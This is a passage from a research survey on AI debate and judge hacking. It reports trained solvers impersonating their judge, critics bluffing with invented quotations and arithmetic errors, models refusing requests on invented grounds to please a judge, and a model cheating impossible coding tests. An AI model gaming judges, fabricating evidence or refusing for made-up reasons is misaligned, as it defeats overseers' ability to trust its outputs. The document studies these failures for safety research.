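In this formula, *e* is the pull of checkable evidence towards the truth, and *b* is the pull of a prejudice that the debater with the false answer exploits. Everything else that affects the verdict, such as a lucky phrase or a misread line, pushes at random in either direction, and σ is the spread (standard deviation) of those pushes. The judge is right whenever the sum of these pulls and pushes points towards the truth. Φ is the normal distribution function, the share of a bell curve below a given value, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%.

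| Situation | *e* | *b* | σ | Judge accuracy, equal debaters | Persuasiveness against an older opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence, no manipulation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 84% | 92% |
| Stronger evidence | 2 | 0 | 1 | 98% | 75% |
| Both sides manipulate equally | 1 | 0 | 3 | 63% | 74% |
| The same, plus a prejudice towards the lie | 1 | 2 | 3 | 37% | 74% |

The second row seems to match the hidden-story experiments, where better debaters found better quotations. In the third row, both sides have learned to manipulate the judge equally well. Their efforts cancel out on average, but one side's trick may work better in any single debate. If each side adds an independent random push with a standard deviation of 2, the total spread becomes √(1² + 2² + 2²) = 3, and the same evidence decides fewer debates. An equally manipulative opponent therefore keeps the lie from having a consistent advantage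 but doesn't restore the judge's accuracy. In the fourth row, the false side can also exploit a prejudice, and the judge does worse than chance.

The last column shows how often each debater beats an older opponent, averaged over true and false positions, if it has an advantage worth 2 whichever answer it defends. It wins well over half the time in every row. Someone who measured only this would see progress in every situation, would rate the first above the second, and could not tell the third from the fourth.

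In the original game, where debaters choose their answers, the third and fourth rows would have opposite effects on training. A judge who is right 63% of the time gives poor verdicts, but telling the truth still wins more often than lying, so a debater trained for long enough should learn to tell the truth. If the judge is right only 37% of the time, the debater should learn to lie. Which one it learns depends on whether *e* is larger than *b*, and reducing the noise does not change that. If σ in the fourth row fell from 3 to 1, the judge would be right only 16% of the time, because the noise would outweigh the prejudice less often.

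Suppose that, in the same example, the honest debater warns the judge about the manipulation, and the warning halves the prejudice in the fourth row from 2 to 1. The prejudice now exactly offsets the evidence, and the judge is right half of the time. If the liar's bogus warning also halves the weight that the judge gives to the evidence, accuracy falls to 43%. The lie then still has the advantage, even though the honest debater has partly exposed the manipulation.

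### When a fair judge still gets it wrong

In the model, the strength of the evidence is fixed, but the rules of a debate affect how much of it reaches the judge. Kovařík and Carey study this with a simple game. The world is a long list of features, the answer to the question depends on some of them, and the debaters take turns revealing features truthfully. The judge updates correctly on each one, but stops after a fixed number and doesn't account for the debaters having chosen which ones to reveal.

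If the honest debater has enough turns to reveal every feature the question depends on, the truth wins. Being even one turn short can break this guarantee. Suppose the question is whether a machine passed all of 12 tests, each of which it had an even chance of passing, and each debater has ten turns. The machine did pass them all. The honest debater reveals ten passes, the opponent spends its turns on irrelevant facts, and the judge correctly puts the chance that the machine also passed the other two at 25%. The judge therefore favors the false answer, even though nobody has lied and the judge is unbiased. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one side needs a longer argument than the other.

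A dishonest debater can also use up the opponent's turns by revealing a fact that would normally rule out the true answer. The honest debater must then use a turn to reveal a second fact that cancels the first. If the judge runs out of patience during this exchange, the verdict depends on a first impression. On other questions, the judge may favor whichever side spoke last. Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the order of speakers as a check, since a debate whose result depends heavily on the order is probably a poor guide to the truth. They note that anchoring and framing could favor the first speaker instead.

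These failures come from worst cases, but the researchers suggest that a biased judge could make them normal. They propose modeling such a judge as one who starts from the wrong prior beliefs. In a version of their game where each fact is independent evidence, the judge's final log-odds for one side equal the starting log-odds plus the strongest evidence that side can present in its turns, minus the strongest evidence the other side can present. If the truth has evidence worth 3 and the falsehood has evidence worth 2, a judge who starts at even odds finishes at 73% for the truth. If the judge instead starts with a prejudice worth 2 against the truth, the final figure is 27%.

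A longer debate would correct a judge who starts with a prejudice if the true side had more good evidence left, since the prejudice counts only once. If the judge instead gives the wrong weight to every argument of a certain kind, a longer debate would not help, because each further argument of that kind would repeat the error. This difference matters because debaters trained to persuade can look for the kinds of argument that the judge weighs wrongly.

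### Optimisation and the errors that reviewers miss

A judge's weaknesses differ from question to question, and a debater can learn through training which questions they matter on. Suppose *e* and σ are both 1 on 100 questions, and on ten of them the false side can exploit a prejudice worth 2. If researchers assign the answers, the judge is right 77% of the time. A debater that chooses its own answers does best by telling the truth on 90 questions and lying on the other ten, where the judge would side with the lie 84% of the time against an equally strong honest opponent. Its answers are then 90% correct, which looks like an improvement, but all of its errors are on questions where the judge is likely to accept them.

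In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make a related argument about AI systems that do safety research. Some of the tasks in this research, such as deciding how much a set of experiments reveals about a future model's behaviour, have no clear test of success, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that if developers train these systems on human approval, the remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, even without deliberate sabotage.

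Filtering alone produces part of this effect. If there are 100 errors of each of two kinds, and reviewers catch 95% of the first kind and 20% of the second, 5 of the first and 80 of the second get through. Training adds to the effect by rewarding the work that got through, so the second kind becomes more common in the next round. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes that are unlike human ones and that reviewers have less practice spotting.

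They argue this but do not test it experimentally. They cite signs that current models behave worse on harder tasks. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when given coding tasks that were impossible to complete. They acknowledge that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but they predict that this will become harder.

The argument applies only partly to debate, because the reviewers in it have no trained opponent pointing out errors. In a debate, an error survives only if the judge misses it and the opponent cannot make it clear. But Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate removes the difficulty. Existing methods break a hard question into smaller ones and rely on a person judging each of these correctly, but experts will still disagree on some of the smaller questions. The researchers consider the breakdown useful as long as the parts are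 easier to judge than the whole, and whether safety research can be divided this way is an open question.

A judge can also go wrong when combining pieces of evidence. Ten papers may each suggest that a model is safe while all relying on the same mistaken assumption, and a judge who treats them as independent will be far too confident. A debate that narrows to one paper could find nothing wrong with it and leave the judge's error uncorrected.

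### When the honest debater cannot find the flaw

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described a failure they called obfuscated arguments, which can occur even when the judge is unprejudiced and attentive. They had tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges, and had repeatedly changed the rules to stop dishonest tactics. For example, if a debater made true claims with a misleading overall implication, the opponent could challenge whether the claims supported the answer. To deal with ambiguity, they let a debater question a copy of the opponent that did not know which part of the argument was in dispute. They had no fix for obfuscated arguments.

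An obfuscated argument is a long argument with a few wrong steps that neither debater can find, though both know its conclusion is false. Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. The honest debater uses a standard test to show that the number has prime factors. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which would be able to factor RSA-2048, which is far harder than showing that factors exist. They don't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain to the judge why factoring is so much harder than testing.

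The arguments Barnes and Christiano built about physics had no such obvious giveaway. The dishonest debater chooses a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if that answer is wrong. It argues for the sub-claim, says that it implies the answer, and then repeats this with more sub-claims. If the answer is wrong and the sub-claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about 1 in 1,000. The argument therefore almost certainly relies on false claims, but the dishonest debater knows no better than its opponent which ones are false. Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics question they studied.

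The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. Barnes and Christiano mapped parts of two honest arguments, and each already had around 30 steps with less than half of it expanded. On individual steps, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most about 4 percentage points (nearly 100% against 96%), but if 30 independent steps each had a 96% chance of being right, there would be only a 29% chance that all of them were. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have to be at least 99% sure of a single step, which the researchers say is probably unreasonable.

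Checking a few steps usually won't distinguish an obfuscated argument from a sound one either, because almost every step in the obfuscated argument will pass. If one step in 100 is flawed, a judge who checks ten at random will miss it 90% of the time. Accepting every argument in which the opponent cannot locate a flaw lets obfuscated arguments win, but rejecting all such arguments also rejects long arguments that are sound.

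In the small model, an obfuscated argument leaves *b* at zero and brings *e* close to zero, because the honest side's knowledge no longer reaches the judge as evidence. It would help to locate the flaw, or to convince the judge that a capable opponent would have found one if it existed. Removing the judge's biases would not help, because *b* is already zero. Honesty training for the honest debater would not help either, because it already tells the judge everything it can justify. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debaters may be reliable only on arguments short enough for them to find a single flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws would not overturn the conclusion.

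Greater ability does not clearly solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. A stronger debater can find flaws that a weaker one would miss, but its equally strong opponent can build longer arguments. A model may also know an answer from patterns it has learned across many examples, and these patterns do not correspond to any step in the argument it has to refute. The evidence for the problem comes from a small group of people who were trying to break the debate method. They were less sure how useful obfuscated arguments were in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater has easier options such as changing the subject. The hidden-story experiments were unlikely to reveal the problem, because an honest debater there can look up the disputed passage. Michael and colleagues left future work on harder questions to determine whether obfuscated arguments become an obstacle in practice.

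## How debaters trained against a fixed model judge learn its weaknesses

Best-of-N selection can only pick from arguments that a model already writes. Training makes winning tactics more common, and each round builds on the model produced by the last. After hundreds of rounds, debaters can arrive at tactics that would almost never appear among 16 samples. If the judge stays the same throughout, they also have hundreds of rounds to learn its weaknesses.

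### From a repeated mistake to a reward

In each training step, the debater receives a problem and writes several responses. The judge reads each response, along with anything the opponent has written, and its votes determine the rewards. The learning algorithm reinforces the responses that scored above the average for that problem. The next step repeats this process with a slightly different debater and the same judge.

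The training algorithm receives only the rewards, so it reinforces a response that won because the judge made a mistake just as it reinforces one that won because it was right. Random mistakes largely cancel out over many problems, but a systematic error reinforces the same behavior again and again. Suppose the judge accepts 60% of wrong solutions written in a confident tone and 30% of those written in a hesitant one. The confident tone then doubles the model's expected reward on every problem it cannot solve. Learning to solve the problem would raise the reward further, but the model may not have the skill yet, whereas a change of tone works immediately and on almost any problem.

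Training can reinforce a tactic only if the model sometimes produces it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied how this affects which of a judge's errors a model exploits first in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They trained a small Qwen model against seven judges, with no opposing debater. Although the judges had a reference answer, most accepted some kinds of response that contained no solution. For each of 14 kinds of empty response, the researchers measured how often the model produced it and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied these two rates by the number of responses per training step and called the result the exposure.

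For example, if the judge accepts an empty response 90% of the time but only one response in 1,000 is empty, a step of 256 responses yields about 0.2 undeserved rewards. If the judge accepts another kind of response 60% of the time and 20 responses in 1,000 are of that kind, the step yields about three. The model should learn the second tactic first, although the judge accepts it less often. In the 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, it always began with the kind of response that had the highest exposure. That was also the kind the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs. In a few runs, the model later switched to a tactic that the judge accepted more often.

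Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on hard problems, which follows from how their training compares each reward with the average for a group of eight responses. If a share *q* of the eight win, each winner's reward is √(7(1 − *q*)/(8*q*)) standard deviations above the average, or about 2.5 with one winner and 0.5 with six. A trick that wins when every honest attempt fails is therefore reinforced much more strongly than one that wins alongside several correct answers.

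To produce these results, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on examples of empty responses, because it otherwise gave them only 19 times in about 175,000. Control runs without this fine-tuning showed no exploitation within 300 steps. In a debate, an opponent could point out a trick and make the judge less likely to accept it, but training would also reward the opponent's own tricks whenever they worked.

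### The Google DeepMind experiment

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues ran this loop with more capable models and an actual debate. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both debaters, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The researchers used half of them for training and half for validation.

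The judge had no reference answers. When the researchers asked the judge model to solve the validation problems itself, it got 67% right. The debaters' model started slightly below that level but soon overtook it, so the judge was worse at math than the debaters for most of the training. The judge was instructed to ignore persuasive language and decide only whether the final answer was correct.

The researchers compared three ways of setting the solver's reward. In the baseline, which is ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model's verdicts replace human ones, and the judge read the solution with no critique. In debate, the judge also read a critique. The solver's reward was *r*, its share of the judge's eight votes, and the critic's was 1 − *r*. In the third, a program compared the final answer with the reference answer, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge's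 verdicts could achieve.

One model learned both roles, so each training example improved only one turn, either the solution or the critique. If the program chose the critique, the model wrote one solution and several different critiques of it, and training reinforced the critiques that won more votes. If the program chose the solution, the model wrote several solutions, each received one critique, and training reinforced only solutions. Both sides wrote reasoning that neither the judge nor the opponent could see. The researchers limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward if it exceeded the limit.

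### Measuring the judge with Matthews correlation

To detect judge hacking, Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Let *TP* be the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts, *FN* the correct ones it rejects, *TN* the wrong ones it rejects and *FP* the wrong ones it accepts. Then

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

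The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. The following invented example, in which 75 of 100 solutions are correct, shows why it is useful here.

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Solver's average reward | Judge accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 0.80 | 85% | 0.58 |
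| Hacked by the solver | 74 of 75 | 22 of 25 | 0.96 | 77% | 0.24 |
| Hacked by the critic | 30 of 75 | 2 of 25 | 0.32 | 53% | 0.30 |

When the solver hacks the judge, the judge's accuracy falls by only 8 points, because most solutions are correct and the judge is right to accept them. The MCC falls by more than half, because the judge barely distinguishes correct solutions from wrong ones. The MCC also falls when the critic persuades the judge to reject correct solutions. Both measures require reference answers, which the researchers did not use in the debaters' rewards.

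### What the solver learned without an opponent

In the baseline, the solver's reward kept rising throughout training. Its accuracy peaked early and then declined, while the judge's MCC fell steadily. The solver was learning to win the judge's approval with wrong solutions, on validation problems as well as training problems.

The solver's most striking tactic was to impersonate the judge or a critic by adding comments to its own solution that approved of its answer. About 90% of its outputs contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by the 60% point. The solver also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared that the problem itself was flawed.

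In one transcript, the solver had to count the orders in which a secretary who always types the top letter in a pile could type the remaining letters after lunch. The solver assumed that the ninth letter always came next, although the secretary might have typed it already or the boss might deliver it later. It then wrote several paragraphs in which an imagined critic found no fault and an imagined judge praised the logic. The real judge restated the argument step by step without questioning the assumption, and accepted the wrong answer.

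During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge had not changed, but the solver had found a style of writing that led the judge to check less.

### What changed when the critic learned too

With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's reward rose less. The solver's accuracy on validation problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% with verified answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and verified answers.

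The size of this gain is uncertain. Kenton and colleagues pooled three baseline runs and four debate runs with different word limits or instructions, but had only one run with verified answers. They estimate a probability above 99.8% that debate had the higher peak, but concede that this figure is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

They consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. In the baseline, a developer with an answer key could stop training when accuracy peaked, but a developer without one would see only a rising reward and keep training. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only about half of each batch trained the solver and partly because the researchers needed a learning rate four times lower to keep training stable.

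The transcripts suggest how the critic helped. In one, the solver was minimizing an expression and assumed that a quantity could reach a certain lower bound. The critic pointed out in under 100 words that at this bound, an equation that needed three real roots had only one. The judge worked through the algebra, confirmed this and rejected the answer. In another, the solver had correctly answered a problem about logarithms, and the critic accused it of contradicting itself over a special case. The judge checked the derivation and dismissed the objection.

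Late in training, the solver no longer impersonated the judge, but it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic became less honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, because conceding lost votes. It either pointed out steps the solver really had skipped or quibbled over the wording of the problem, for example by asking whether the numbers had to be real. The quibbles sometimes won a few votes but seldom a majority. The critic behaved the same way when it was instead instructed to give the strongest evidence against the solution.

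Training the critic along with the solver seems to matter. In preliminary experiments, debates against a critic that did not learn gave results similar to the baseline or worse, as did debates in which the judge could declare a draw. The solver may learn to get around an unchanging critic, as it does a fixed judge.

When the judge saw two solutions and had to say which was better, the solver hacked the judge faster than in the baseline. In the reading-comprehension debates of Arnesen and colleagues, by contrast, most of the benefit came from putting two opposing speeches side by side. Those speeches defended different answers, whereas two solutions by the same model may share both an answer and a trick, so that neither gives the judge a reason to distrust the other. Kenton and colleagues also required the solver to write in short numbered steps so that the judge could check each one, but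 accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster.

Debaters that keep adapting to each other might also cycle through strategies without improving, as Irving and colleagues had feared. To check this, the researchers matched solvers from various points in training against critics from slightly earlier and later points. Both sides improved at first and seemed to level off by about 40% of the way through training, with no clear sign of cycling.

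### How the critic hacked the judge

These results depended on the word limits. In preliminary experiments without them, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy collapsed as a result.

The post also explains why a dishonest critic is not necessarily a problem. Users see only the solver's first answer, so the critic's arguments matter only for their effect on the solver. The researchers compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as forcefully as possible whether or not the client is guilty. A critic that looks hard for flaws will sometimes invent them, and the solver should learn to write solutions that hold up against its criticism.

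But the solver can learn this only if correct solutions win more often than wrong ones. If the critic defeats every solution, all the solver's attempts at a problem receive the same reward and there is nothing to reinforce. If it defeats nearly all of them, the few that win may do so for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. The critic also has an advantage in this version of debate because it reads the solution before replying, while the solver has to prepare for any possible objection.

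Limits of up to 150 words kept the critic from taking over, although at 150 words it became more aggressive, used bold type and occasionally dominated. Even within the limits, the critic wrote in capitals and demanded that the judge reject the solution because of some catastrophic flaw. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that explaining a subtle error to a weaker judge may take more than 150 words, so a limit that stops the critic from overwhelming the judge can also stop it from making its best case.

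The researchers also weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems on its own. Without a critic, the solver hacked this judge faster than the standard one. With a critic, the weakened judge's MCC fell less than it did without one, but much more than the standard judge's had.

Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. When its objections were valid, they were almost always about copying mistakes. The judge could have checked any quotation against the problem and solution it was given, but it often accepted the critic's claims anyway. Unlike the hidden-story debates, these had no software to verify quotations.

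When the solver could reply to the critique, the weakened judge's MCC was more stable and the solver was more accurate, nearly matching its accuracy under the standard judge with no rebuttal. The judge again paid more attention to the mathematics, even though the solver's rebuttals used capitals, bold type and accusations against the critic. One possible explanation is that the two sides' bluster partly cancelled out, so more verdicts depended on the mathematics. The extra round made no difference with the standard judge because its verdicts were already stable with a single critique.

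### Debaters told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the rewards would override an instruction to deceive, by telling the solver to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. At first it complied, making strange leaps in logic and sometimes mentioning that it was supposed to be wrong. Training then raised its accuracy to about the same peak as with normal instructions, both with and without a critic. The researchers think solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

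Under the weakened judge, the researchers also told the critic to steer the judge towards the wrong verdict in every case. This critic invented arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge kept believing it. The rewards can explain why the critic behaved differently from the solver. A solver risks losing votes when it gives wrong answers, but a critic earns votes by attacking a correct solution, so the instruction to lie about correct solutions matched the critic's reward. The judge's verdicts were less accurate than with a normal critic, but the solver's accuracy improved by a similar amount.

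The researchers describe this as a mild test. The misleading behaviour came from instructions that training could easily override. A model that had learned deceptive habits in earlier training might be harder to correct.

### Teaching the critic to tell the truth

To test whether the critic bluffed because it could not tell which solutions were wrong, the researchers kept the solver fixed and trained the critic with the reference answers in two ways. In one experiment, the critic earned its reward by classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict by supporting correct solutions and refuting wrong ones, and its reward rose only slowly.

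The two rewards are not directly comparable, and the researchers do not know why the second task was so hard. They suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have changed its answer too rarely. The rules may also have contributed, because only the final answer counts. A flawed argument can still reach the right number, so showing that a step is wrong doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. The judge can only be sure by solving the problem itself, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

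Whatever the cause, this result weakens the assumption that a debater that knows the truth can win by explaining it. The critic could identify wrong solutions but had difficulty getting a weaker model to accept its assessment. In the main experiment, the critic had the easier task of making any solution look bad.

### Why hacking spreads so easily

Kenton and colleagues conclude that with current models, judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. They also hypothesise that strong enough optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something prevents it. Every solver they trained against a judge without an opponent learned to hack the judge, which supports this hypothesis. But in experiments by Lyu and colleagues, one judge accepted almost none of the empty responses, and the model did not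 learn to exploit it within 300 steps. That judge had a reference answer, which makes its task much easier than a debate judge's.

Hacking also carries over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with only a fifth of the problems. With verified answers as the reward, the solver learned the training problems faster but did worse on new ones, as expected from overfitting. With the judge's verdicts as the reward, the gap between performance on training problems and on new ones grew much less. The researchers suggest that a judge makes the same errors on every kind of question, whereas a method for solving one problem often does not help with the next. For example, a solver that has learned to write approving comments in the judge's voice can add them to any answer.

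A few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore teach the model a tactic that it then uses everywhere. Testing the model on new questions also won't expose the hacking if the same judge marks the test, because the reward will be high there too.

### A similar experiment where hacking got worse

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge's verdicts became less reliable.

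A solver can improve while its judge gets worse. The table's hacked judge, an invented example, accepts only 40% of correct solutions, but it accepts just 8% of wrong ones, so a correct solution is still five times as likely to win. The algorithm compares the solver's attempts with each other, so a critic that lowers all their chances does not change which of them does best. The solver stops learning only when the critic's tricks work equally well against right and wrong solutions. Solver accuracy and the judge's MCC can therefore move in opposite directions in the same run, and a study needs to report both.

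Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to task difficulty. Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct on MATH, an established set of competition problems. Kenton and colleagues say this model could solve most of the problems and judge most of the solutions correctly before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (roughly, word fragments), which made the solver artificially weak. DeepMind's solver and critic still had a lot to learn about mathematics. The DeepMind team also used more capable models and updated all their parameters.

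This explanation is plausible, because a critic facing mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find and can win more often by inventing some. But the two experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference mattered. Word limits could be just as important, since DeepMind's own critic dominated the debate when its length was not limited. Both teams may have seen much the same tendency, with one of them finding a way to contain it.

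### Testing the exploits on another judge

Reference answers can show that a judge is making more mistakes, but not whether another judge would make the same ones. Researchers can test this with a held-out judge, one that played no part in the training. They give both judges responses from before and after training and compare how often each judge accepts the wrong ones. If only the training judge has become easier to fool, the model has learned exploits specific to that judge, but if both have, at least some of the exploits are general.

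In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) carried out such a test without debate. A small Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without a reference and trained on its own preferences. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while only about 20% were correct throughout. When the same training method rewarded correct answers instead, this inflation did not occur. Zhou then gave the wrong answers from before and after training to several other judges:

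| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |

The error rate rose by about 26 percentage points for the training judge and by 9 to 20 points for the other judges. Much of what the model had learned therefore also worked on judges it had not been trained against, including two from different developers. The effect may be smaller in ordinary use, because the model had to answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left it many wrong answers to make convincing.

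Wang found less transfer in some cases. He took wrong answers that had fooled various Qwen judges and gave them to a Llama judge. On his scale, 0 means the new judge accepts a model's wrong answers no more often than it did before the model was trained, and 1 means it accepts all of them. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge scored 0.05 for one model and −0.18 for another, so they hardly worked on Llama. Answers that had fooled the two stronger Qwen judges scored between 0.07 and 0.36, although some of these were correct answers that the marking program had misread. A model may be able to beat a weak judge with mistakes that a different judge would catch, but need more convincing mistakes to beat a stronger one.

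Arnesen and colleagues ran a test of this kind with GPT-4o, but neither the DeepMind team nor Wells and colleagues report one, so it is unclear how much of the impersonation, bluffing and invented quotation in DeepMind's transcripts was specific to Flash Lite. The critic's use of length probably was not, since many models and people share the bias toward length. It is harder to guess whether the impersonation was, but giving the saved transcripts to a few unrelated models would test this with fairly little compute.

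Even a good result on a held-out judge can mislead. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer general requests that have no answer key. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as their held-out standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. When the smaller judge scored without reasoning first, the model's scores from that judge rose while its scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell, which revealed the hacking. When the smaller judge reasoned before scoring, the model scored well with both.

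When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the model had learned to refuse requests on invented grounds and to vouch for its own refusal. This also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark called Arena-Hard, where a model with 8 billion parameters won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, so this result is more surprising than the success with gpt-oss-120b. The smaller judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and probably picked up its weaknesses.

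Kenton and colleagues propose that future debate experiments on tasks without an answer key could use a more powerful held-out judge in its place. Such a judge would catch exploits that depend on the quirks of the training judge. But it would have approved the invented refusals, which people found by reading the model's output.

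## How the gap in ability changes the outcome

Developers would use debate mainly where the judge is weaker than the debaters, so it matters how much weaker a judge can be before manipulation outweighs the help it gets from the debate. Comparing strong judges with weak ones doesn't settle this, because four things tend to change together: the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, how much more capable the debaters are than the judge (the capability gap), any difference in capability between the two debaters, and how strongly selection or training has pushed the debaters towards whatever wins this particular judge's votes.

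When the DeepMind team weakened its judge, the judge's ability fell and the gap between judge and debaters widened at the same time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also changes both at once, because its debater stays the same and only the judges vary. If resistance to hacking depends on the judge's own ability, a good enough judge could serve for several generations of debaters, but if it depends on the gap, the judge has to improve whenever the debaters do.

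### Judge ability or capability gap

Wang designed his experiment to separate these two explanations. He trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. They initially solved 33% and 61% of the held-out test problems. The judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Each judge read a problem and a solution, with no reference answer and no critic. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "yes" over "no" when asked whether the final answer was correct. The experiment covered 12 model-judge pairings.

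For each pairing, Wang set a score threshold at which the judge accepted 80% of the correct answers before training. He then tracked how many wrong answers passed the same threshold. He converted this to a fooled fraction, on the same 0-to-1 scale as in his Llama test, so one pairing's rise from 27% to 86% counts as about 0.8. He recorded how many training steps the fraction took to reach 0.5 and its average over steps 101 to 150.

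He measured a judge's ability by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. For the gap, he converted the judge's AUC and the model's accuracy to log-odds and subtracted the second from the first. In 11 of the 12 pairings the judge was at least as large as the model, so a large gap here means a large lead for the judge. Before running most of the experiment, he picked out two comparisons in which the gap and the judge's ability pointed in opposite directions:

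| Comparison | Model | Judge | Judge's lead | Judge's AUC | Steps to 0.5 | Later fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5B | Qwen 3B | 2.40 | 0.84 | 26 | 0.82 |
| First | 1.5B | Qwen 7B | 1.49 | 0.87 | 90 | 0.41 |
| Second | 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | 1.76 | 0.74 | 19 | 0.98 |
| Second | 1.5B | Qwen 3B | 0.99 | 0.81 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the judge was manipulated sooner and more completely when the debaters' lead was larger, so a large lead did not protect the judge. The judge with the higher AUC did better.

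Across all 12 pairings, judges with a higher AUC had a lower fooled fraction (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The gap's correlation with the fooled fraction was −0.30, and its interval included zero. For the speed of hacking, neither correlation was clearly different from zero. Wang concludes that he cannot formally separate the two explanations, the judge's ability and the gap. With only two trained models, the gap is the judge's ability minus one of two constants, so the two measures rise and fall almost together.

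The results also don't contradict the DeepMind team, which expects hacking to get worse when the judge is weaker than the model. Wang tried only one judge smaller than its model, and it solved the test problems about as well as the model did (58.5% against 61%). The model fooled this judge almost completely, with a fraction of 0.98, but it had already reached 0.97 against a larger judge, so there was hardly any room for the smaller one to do worse.

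A judge's ability also depends on more than its size. Within each family, the larger judge resisted better, but judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters ended at 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. Most of the answers that fooled them were fluent solutions with a wrong method or an arithmetic error. In one, the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31, and the 7B Qwen judge accepted it. These judges answered in one word without reasoning first, so a judge that worked through the sum might have caught the mistake.

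Training against these judges did little to improve the models' mathematics. Average accuracy on the test problems did not rise by more than 4 percentage points in any pairing, and under the weakest OLMo judge the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model gained about 5 points, so the judge's reward had limited improvement, at least for that model.

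### How hard the debaters have optimised

Researchers can measure optimisation by how far a model's answers have moved from those of the original model. The usual measure is KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much more likely each answer the new model gives has become. For best-of-*N*, the KL divergence is at most ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*. When *N* is 16, this limit is about 1.8, which corresponds to a typical answer being about six times as likely as before.

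In the first comparison, by the time the fooled fraction of the judge reached 0.3, the 0.5B model had moved by 5.0 to 7.3 against its 3B judge, and the 1.5B model had moved by 13.5 to 15.8 against the 7B judge. A movement of 5 makes a typical answer about 150 times as likely, and one of 15.8 makes it several million times as likely. The comparison with best-of-N is rough, because reinforcement learning also changes answers in ways that don't affect the reward. But it suggests that a judge can look safe under best-of-16 and still be open to hacking by a trained model.

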